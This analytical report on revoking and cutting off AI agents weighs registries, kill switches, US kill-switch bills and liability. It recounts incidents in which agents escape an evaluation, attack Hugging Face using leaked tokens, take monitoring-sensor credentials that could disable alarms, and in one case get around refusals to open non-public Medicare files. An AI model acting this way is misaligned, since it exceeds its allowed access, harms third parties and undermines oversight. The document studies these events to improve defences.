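Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

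OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server's address and the same outside storage account. Nine days after the first intrusion, the two companies knew they were probably investigating the same incident.

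Detection was fairly quick here, and attribution took most of the nine days. An index record would probably not have made attribution much faster. The agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and they sent some of their traffic through a program that somebody else was running on rented machines, so the activity Hugging Face saw pointed to other people. A registry can help identify an agent that signs its requests with its own key, but not one that uses other people's credentials.

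Even a name found during an investigation can mislead a registry into delisting the wrong publisher. Dubach reports that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was using, had no part in OpenAI's deployment of it. An unknown third party had set up the outside program the agents used and labelled it CyberGym.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to an evaluation run whose agents were using a software server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had failed, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It started a rebuilt server early on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the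 rebuilt server. Revoking the credentials had delayed this by only a little more than two days, because new runs could find other weaknesses in the same server.

Responders began to stop the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Part of the delay came after detection, when responders had seen the activity but didn't think it serious enough to end the run. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

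#### The Medicare portal

The other incident took much longer to detect. In the transcript of his New York *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines on 18 June got around repeated refusals and opened non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June.

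Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the intrusion to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and test runs. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) similarly says OpenAI identified the activity in mid-August. Detection therefore took about 54 days. Attribution took almost no additional time, because OpenAI found the intrusion in the records of its own agents.

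OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. They began to verify the report after the weekend, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening.

The content of the notice may have slowed the response. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, and Services Australia initially marked the incident as low impact. Later in September, according to Anews, OpenAI said the agent had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. A registry that received a similarly mild first report might leave an agent listed while it looked for more evidence.

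| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after 54 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July, after 9 days | 10 September, after 83 days |
| The victim ended the access or closed the portal | By 13 July, after 2 days | 15 September, after 88 days |

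The 88 days show how long a service can remain open to an attack that its operator hasn't noticed. They don't measure how long it took to cut off the agent. OpenAI found no evidence of continuing access, so the agent had probably finished its task long before Services Australia closed the portal.

These delays are far longer than those in NANDA's design. At ten calls a second, an agent could make 7.8 million calls in nine days, 36 times as many as in the six hours that an endpoint can stay cached. Reducing those six hours to one second would shorten a total delay of nine days and six hours by less than 3%, or by less than 0.5% if detection took 54 days.

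Two incidents are too few to establish a typical time. They are also a biased sample, because people rarely publish timelines for agents they stop within a minute and can't publish them for agents they never detect.

When detection is slow, the evidence can also be deleted before anyone looks for it. The sample AgentFacts document in the 2025 NANDA paper keeps its performance data for seven days and appears to record only one request in ten. Under those settings, the records from the first day of the Hugging Face attack would have been deleted by the time OpenAI made the connection, and any single harmful request would have had a 90% chance of never being recorded. A registry could speed up attribution by requiring publishers to keep complete records of payments and other risky actions for several months, though those records would contain a lot of information about customers.

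### The delays in the three test cases

The bakery cases show when faster revocation is worthwhile. The times in this table are illustrative assumptions. In each case, relying parties keep using an old record for up to an hour after the decision, then all refuse the agent.

| Delay | The bakery's agent takes money for cakes that never arrive | A customer has hijacked the agent | An impostor has the bakery's signing key |
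|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Attribution | None | 12 hours | None |
| Decision | 3 days | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Publication, propagation and enforcement | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 10 days 1 hour | 3 days 14 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Share of the total after the decision | 0.4% | 1.2% | 80% |

In the fraud case, customers order cakes a week ahead, so nobody complains until the first one fails to arrive. Attribution is immediate because the agent signed the orders with the bakery's genuine key. The decision takes three days because an outsider has to make it, and the bakery may claim that its oven broke down. Checking the agent's status before every order would shorten the ten days by at most an hour. The registry would do better to handle complaints faster or to have customers' money held until the cakes arrive.

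The hijacked agent leaks addresses without disrupting any orders, so the first sign of trouble comes after three days, when customers start to receive strange messages. The bakery then has to work out that the addresses came from its ordering agent and not from its newsletter or its delivery firm. Once it knows, it has good reason to act, and it can shut the agent down itself. Doing so stops the leak even if relying parties haven't yet fetched a new record, unless the attacker has already copied the addresses.

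The key theft differs because the table assumes that clients require signed descriptions to appear in a public log, which the bakery's software monitors. The bakery knows within minutes that somebody else has used its key, and its issuer accepts its backup proof of identity ten minutes later. Most of the harm can then occur while clients are still using old copies. Checking status on every call would cut the total from 75 minutes to about 15. Without the log, the bakery might not learn of the theft until customers asked about missing orders, and quick revocation would again help little.

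All three cases allow an hour for the last three delays, which may be optimistic. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with 16 hosts, half the gateways kept accepting calls because a revocation never reached them. An enforcement failure like this can continue indefinitely, so even the case with the shortest total could end up taking the longest.

### Kill switches

A company may not need to wait for an index to cut off an agent. Software vendors sell "kill switches" that let an administrator disable an agent within seconds. That speed is plausible for a company whose agents all run on its own machines or send every call through one gateway, since there are no distant caches to update. If the bakery had such a switch, it could stop its hijacked agent faster than any registry could.

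But somebody has to identify the agent before they can use the switch, and a faster switch doesn't shorten that step. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face and could have stopped them at any point. It didn't do so in the week after the attack because it didn't know they were responsible.

After the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders took time to decide what to switch off. They began to stop the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a storage service for passwords and keys, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. Stopping a program does not undo the access it has created for others, so responders deleted that account early on 20 July. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

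OpenAI also needed to find every copy, since an owner can shut down only the agents it knows about. By 23 July it had reports that all work with the family of research models was shut down, but it then found another version with little traffic, which it shut down on 29 July.

The agents might also interfere with the kill switch. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to disable the alarm or the control that was meant to stop it. OpenAI concludes that companies need several independent controls, so that an agent can't escape by defeating just one. For a kill switch, this would mean running it on a separate system with separate passwords.

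Automatic detection could make kill switches much more useful. After the incident, OpenAI ran the automated review from its products on some of the agents' recorded runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If the same system had been connected to a kill switch, the delay might have fallen from days to seconds, and faster propagation would then have shortened it noticeably.

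A test on runs already known to be dangerous doesn't show how often such a system would stop harmless agents. If it wrongly flagged one call in a million, it would shut down a harmless agent that made ten calls a second about once every 28 hours.

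## Who can order a cut-off and who can contest it

After someone detects a bad agent, a party with the power to order a cut-off still has to do so. At least seven kinds of party have that power, each over a different part of the agent's access.

| Party | What it can stop | How widely | Evidence it would probably act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The program, its description and its own signatures | Everywhere, if it controls every copy and every key | Its own logs and customers' complaints |
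| Credential issuer | Acceptance of the credentials it signed | Relying parties that require those credentials and check their status | A failed audit or proof of a stolen key |
| Registry operator | New lookups | Its own users, and downstream registries that copy the removal | Complaints, or a false claim to an identity |
| Downstream registry | Its own listing of the agent | Its own users | A status change in the original registry, or its own scans |
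| Hosting company | The program or files on its machines | Everyone who uses that copy | Abuse reports, traffic logs or a court order |
| Relying party | Its own dealings with the agent | Itself | Anything it finds convincing |
| State | Whatever it can lawfully order the others to stop | As far as its courts and agencies can enforce an order | Whatever the law requires |

Raskar and colleagues intended to divide control. They describe the NANDA index as a quilt of registries and write that NANDA "need not authenticate, authorize and govern all agents". Credential issuers operate in separate trust zones. Publishers choose where to store their AgentFacts documents. One option is IPFS, a storage network in which many machines can hold the same file, so other copies may remain available after one host deletes its own.

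Suppose the dishonest bakery doesn't want to stop its agent, which keeps taking money for cakes that never arrive. Delisting the agent doesn't affect customers who have saved its address, and revoking its audit credential affects only those who insist on an audit. If the cloud provider stops the program, the bakery can restart it at another provider and publish the new address in its AgentFacts document without changing the index. A court can order the local companies to act, but it may have no power over a host abroad.

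An honest bakery can shut down its own program if it is hijacked, but it can't shut down an impostor's. So no single party in NANDA's design can stop the agent everywhere in all three cases.

In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs an agent-monitoring company, compares a universal kill switch to shutting down the internet globally. He advises companies to control their own agents and keep outside ones from abusing their systems. The article also notes that a single company can face a dispute over whether the software vendor or its own head of IT should trigger the switch.

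### The argument for one authority

A supporter of central control could argue as follows:

1. Harm grows for as long as a bad agent keeps working.
2. Most relying parties cannot detect the problem themselves.
3. One signal that everybody obeys stops the agent sooner than many separate decisions.
4. Therefore, one authority should have the power to cut off any agent.

Delaying a cut-off usually increases the harm. A hijacked agent that leaks an address with every order does more damage each hour. But some agents finish before anyone can act. The one that opened the Medicare files probably did, and a faster cut-off would not have undone the damage.

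The claim about detection is also well supported by the bakery cases. It is a good reason to collect complaints in one place, but a weaker reason to let whoever collects them cut agents off, since a registry could publish a warning and let each café decide. A central authority wouldn't see the agents' conversations either, so it would depend on the same complaints.

A common signal is the fastest way to cut off an agent only once somebody has decided to do so, and only if the signal reaches every gateway. In the experiment with 16 hosts, it did not reach them all. In the earlier example of the hijacked agent, detection and attribution took 84 of the 86 hours, so even a perfect signal could have saved at most two.

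The conclusion also depends on the authority seldom being wrong. Suppose one authority has a 1% chance each year of wrongly removing an honest bakery, which would then lose all its customers at once. If five independent registries with the same error rate each serve a fifth of the customers, the chance of at least one wrongful removal rises to about 5%, but the chance that all five make the mistake is one in ten billion. The expected loss is the same, but the bakery can survive losing a fifth of its orders. Real registries would often rely on the same reports, so their mistakes would be less independent.

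A shared warning service therefore seems easier to justify than a central authority with binding powers. It would provide most of the benefit of pooling complaints, and a café could still deal with a bakery it knew to be honest. However, some relying parties would ignore correct warnings.

### DigiCert's mass revocation of July 2024

The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements already oblige issuers of web certificates to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that their check of domain control was unreliable. This applies even if the customer did nothing wrong.

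On 29 July 2024, DigiCert announced that it would revoke certificates because of an error in its own checks. It counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. To prove control of a domain, these customers had added a random value to their DNS records. The rules required an underscore before the value so that it could not match a real domain name, but part of DigiCert's system had failed to add the underscore since August 2019. The certificates therefore broke the rule, even though DigiCert considered the chance of such a match practically negligible.

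Many customers could not replace their certificates in a day. Alegeus, which provides technology for health benefit accounts, obtained a temporary restraining order from the federal court in Utah on 30 July that stopped DigiCert from revoking the company's certificates. Such an order keeps things as they are for a short time and does not decide who is right. DigiCert said that some operators of critical infrastructure also needed longer. After talking to browser makers, it extended the deadline from 24 hours to five days for customers who qualified for a delay, and set 3 August as the final date for every affected certificate, without exceptions.

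Since March 2025, Mozilla's Root Store Policy 3.0 has required issuers to plan for mass revocations. The CA/Browser Forum's Ballot SC-089 added a similar duty to the Baseline Requirements from December 2025, with yearly tests of the plan. Neither change lengthened the 24-hour deadline.

A fixed deadline helps relying parties, because an issuer would otherwise be tempted to protect paying customers. But the Baseline Requirements set the same 24-hour deadline for revoking a certificate over a missing underscore as over a stolen key. An agent registry could base its deadlines on the danger, suspending an agent immediately for a stolen key and allowing several weeks for a paperwork error. It would need to fix the categories in advance, because an issuer under pressure will be inclined to call its own error harmless.

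DigiCert's customers could also get new certificates, since nobody had accused them of anything. Their main burden was installing the replacements. An agent that renews its credentials automatically might recover from the same error in minutes, but one that needs a new audit could be unable to operate for weeks.

### Wrongful revocation

In the DigiCert case, the issuer admitted a technical breach. In other cases, the reason for a revocation may be mistaken or dishonest. An automated system mistakenly deleted legitimate packages from NuGet, and a registry could make the same mistake with agents that share a component.

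A revocation can also result from coercion. A government might order a registry to remove a newspaper's agent, or a large customer might threaten to leave unless the registry delists a rival. If a single authority controls revocation, the government or customer only has to pressure one organisation. Independent registries in several countries are harder to coerce, but an honest court would also have more trouble enforcing its orders against them.

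To forge a revocation, an attacker must either obtain the issuer's or registry's signing key or persuade its staff that a false request comes from the publisher. If everyone obeyed one authority, a thief with its key could disable every agent in the network. A thief who signs a revocation request with a publisher's stolen key does little extra damage, because the publisher needs to revoke that key anyway.

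A false report can get an agent suspended without a stolen key. Suppose a rival bakery reports Moon Bakery's agent for fraud on the Friday before Mother's Day. The registry suspends the agent, investigates, finds nothing and restores it on Monday. By then Moon Bakery has lost its busiest weekend of the year, and the rival may have gained the orders. ClawHub automatically hides skills after a few reports, so it would have the same weakness. A registry could require a deposit with each report and keep it if the report proves malicious, but this would also discourage honest customers who have just lost money.

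### How well the safeguards work

Suspending an agent before revoking its credentials reduces the cost of a mistake. Suppose somebody reports that an agent is leaking addresses. If the report is true, the agent does $100 of harm an hour. If it is false, a cut-off costs the bakery $200 an hour. An investigation takes 24 hours, and p is the probability that the report is true. Acting at once is worthwhile if

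p × $100 × 24 > (1 − p) × $200 × R

where R is the number of hours that an innocent agent stays cut off. With a suspension that ends as soon as the investigation does, R is 24, and the registry should act if p is above 67%. If it revokes the credential instead, and the bakery needs five days to get a new one and restore its listings, R is 120. The registry should then act only if p is above 91%. Suspension lets it act on weaker evidence, but only if somebody lifts the suspension promptly. An automatic end date would help an innocent bakery, and it would also help a dishonest one that can wait.

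Requiring several signatures protects against one corrupt or careless official. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 5% chance of approving a wrongful revocation. If two of them must agree and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the revocation is approved falls to about 0.7%. The protection is much weaker if the reviewers all read the same fabricated complaint. Reviewers in different countries protect better against coercion than three employees of one company. Requiring two of three signatures need not cause much delay. If each reviewer has a 90% chance of being available within an hour, at least two will be available 97% of the time, while all three will be available only 73% of the time.

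Stated reasons help both the publisher and relying parties. Web revocation lists can already include a reason code, which can distinguish a stolen key from a closed website. If a registry gives "stolen key" as the reason, a café knows to reject messages signed with that key, and the bakery knows what to replace. An attacker may learn from a detailed explanation how the registry detected the problem, so the registry might send the full evidence only to the publisher and a reviewer, but it should still publish at least the category and the date.

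A public log of revocations lets outsiders notice patterns, though it does not prevent wrongful revocations. Outsiders could see, for example, if a registry removed ten bakeries' agents every month after complaints from the same competitor, but they couldn't tell from the log alone whether the complaints were true. A false accusation would also stay in the log uncorrected unless the registry added the result of the appeal.

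The MCP Registry sets no deadline for deciding appeals, so a publisher could win after its customers have gone elsewhere. In the DigiCert case a court acted within about a day, but few small publishers can afford an emergency lawsuit. A registry could promise that someone who did not make the original decision will review every suspension within 24 hours. That seems the most useful of these safeguards for a small business, though it requires staff at weekends. Even with this review, Moon Bakery would have lost a day's orders because of the malicious report before Mother's Day.

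### The shutdown bills in the US Congress

Congress is considering a central power of this kind over AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. Otherwise, he or another member will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in the House Democratic leadership by then.

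The text dated 13 July of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it:

- operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a system that incorporates one;
- makes that technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar;
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates.

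A registry that only answers lookups does not meet this definition. If a large model developer also runs a registry, the bill covers the developer, but the powers it creates concern the model and access to it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could bring in more companies that way, but extending them to a directory that contains no AI would be difficult because the bill is about AI systems.

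The bill could still affect listed agents through the companies that supply their models, which are not in the table of powers. Many publishers rent a model instead of running their own. Covered companies would have to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and an emergency order could require them to do so. If the bakery's agent depended on a suspended account, it would stop working, although its listing and credentials would remain valid. The bakery could then switch to another supplier or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Congressman Ted Lieu says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

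An emergency order requires a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This kind has no minimum harm, so read literally it could include the hijacked bakery agent, though any order must be proportionate. The dishonest bakery's agent probably doesn't meet this description if the bakery counts as the operator, because the agent does what the bakery wants. The definition also excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, began inside such a test.

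Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would have no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify this through an audit, operational data or an inspection. This check is stricter than anything in NANDA's design. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

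The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives these rights only to the covered company. A bakery that lost its model account would receive a notice where practicable but could not appeal under the bill, even if it suffered most of the loss.

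Critics doubt that the government would use the power well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says such a law is unlikely to let the government end a cyber intrusion immediately and far more likely to lead to misuse or unforeseen problems. He also expects companies to do the minimum the rules require. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight if officials order it too aggressively or without clear standards. The bill partly addresses this concern by directing the department to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

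Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, announced in September, would leave the decision to the developer. Kennedy described it as a rule for anyone selling "an advanced AI model" in the United States, so it would not apply to registries either. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Paul's objection blocked unanimous consent but did not formally defeat the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

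The Stop Rogue AI Act, which ITPro says its sponsors introduced on 15 September, is more relevant to registries. It would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on agents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), these would cover how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor their actions. Registries might follow the guidelines when designing their records, but as described, the guidelines would not give anyone the power to order a delisting.

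### Liability after revocation

Cutting off an agent may not end its publisher's responsibility for what the agent does next. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Under AULA, a registry ties each AI system to an identified legal person, and software checks the agent's acts against machine-readable legal terms as it works. They present revocation as a "legal kill switch" that ends the agent's authority, but they list residual common law liability among the design's limits.

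That liability comes from an old rule about people who act for others. Suppose a shop's buyer has ordered flour from the same mill for years. The shop dismisses the buyer but does not tell the mill, and the buyer places another order. The shop may have to pay, because its own conduct gave the mill good reason to think the buyer still had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It can continue after the real authority ends, until the other side has notice of the change or other facts make its belief unreasonable.

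The same could happen with the bakery's agent. Suppose the bakery revokes the agent's credential at noon because of a pricing fault. At 12:30, a café that has used the agent every day for a year orders 200 loaves at half price. The café's saved copy of the record is still valid, and nobody has told the café about the revocation. The bakery might have to deliver the bread at that price or compensate the café, even though the technical records show that the agent's authority ended at noon.

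The café's position is weaker if it agreed to check the agent's status before each order and didn't, or if the price was so low that it should have suspected a fault. It seems unsettled whether an entry on a public status list is enough notice by itself. A registry could reduce this uncertainty by stating in its terms when a revocation counts as notice, but the terms would bind only relying parties that had accepted them.

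The bakery should therefore tell its regular customers directly and keep proof that it did. An acknowledged notice could help show in court that the café had received the warning before it ordered, even if it doesn't prove that the café's software has started refusing the agent.

A program is not a legal person, so the rule for human agents may not apply to it directly. Courts can reach a similar result by treating the program's statements as those of the business that uses it. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

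The bakery has a better defence against orders the impostor placed, because it never gave the impostor any authority. It could lose some of that defence if it learned of the theft and let its customers keep trusting the old key.

Blycha and colleagues also argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. They say published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a business cannot excuse itself by saying it did not expect the particular act. They describe strict liability, under which whoever deploys an agent pays for its harm even without fault, as an open legal question. Under such a rule, prompt revocation would still reduce the bakery's losses, but the bakery would have to pay for the harm already done even if it could prove it had acted promptly.
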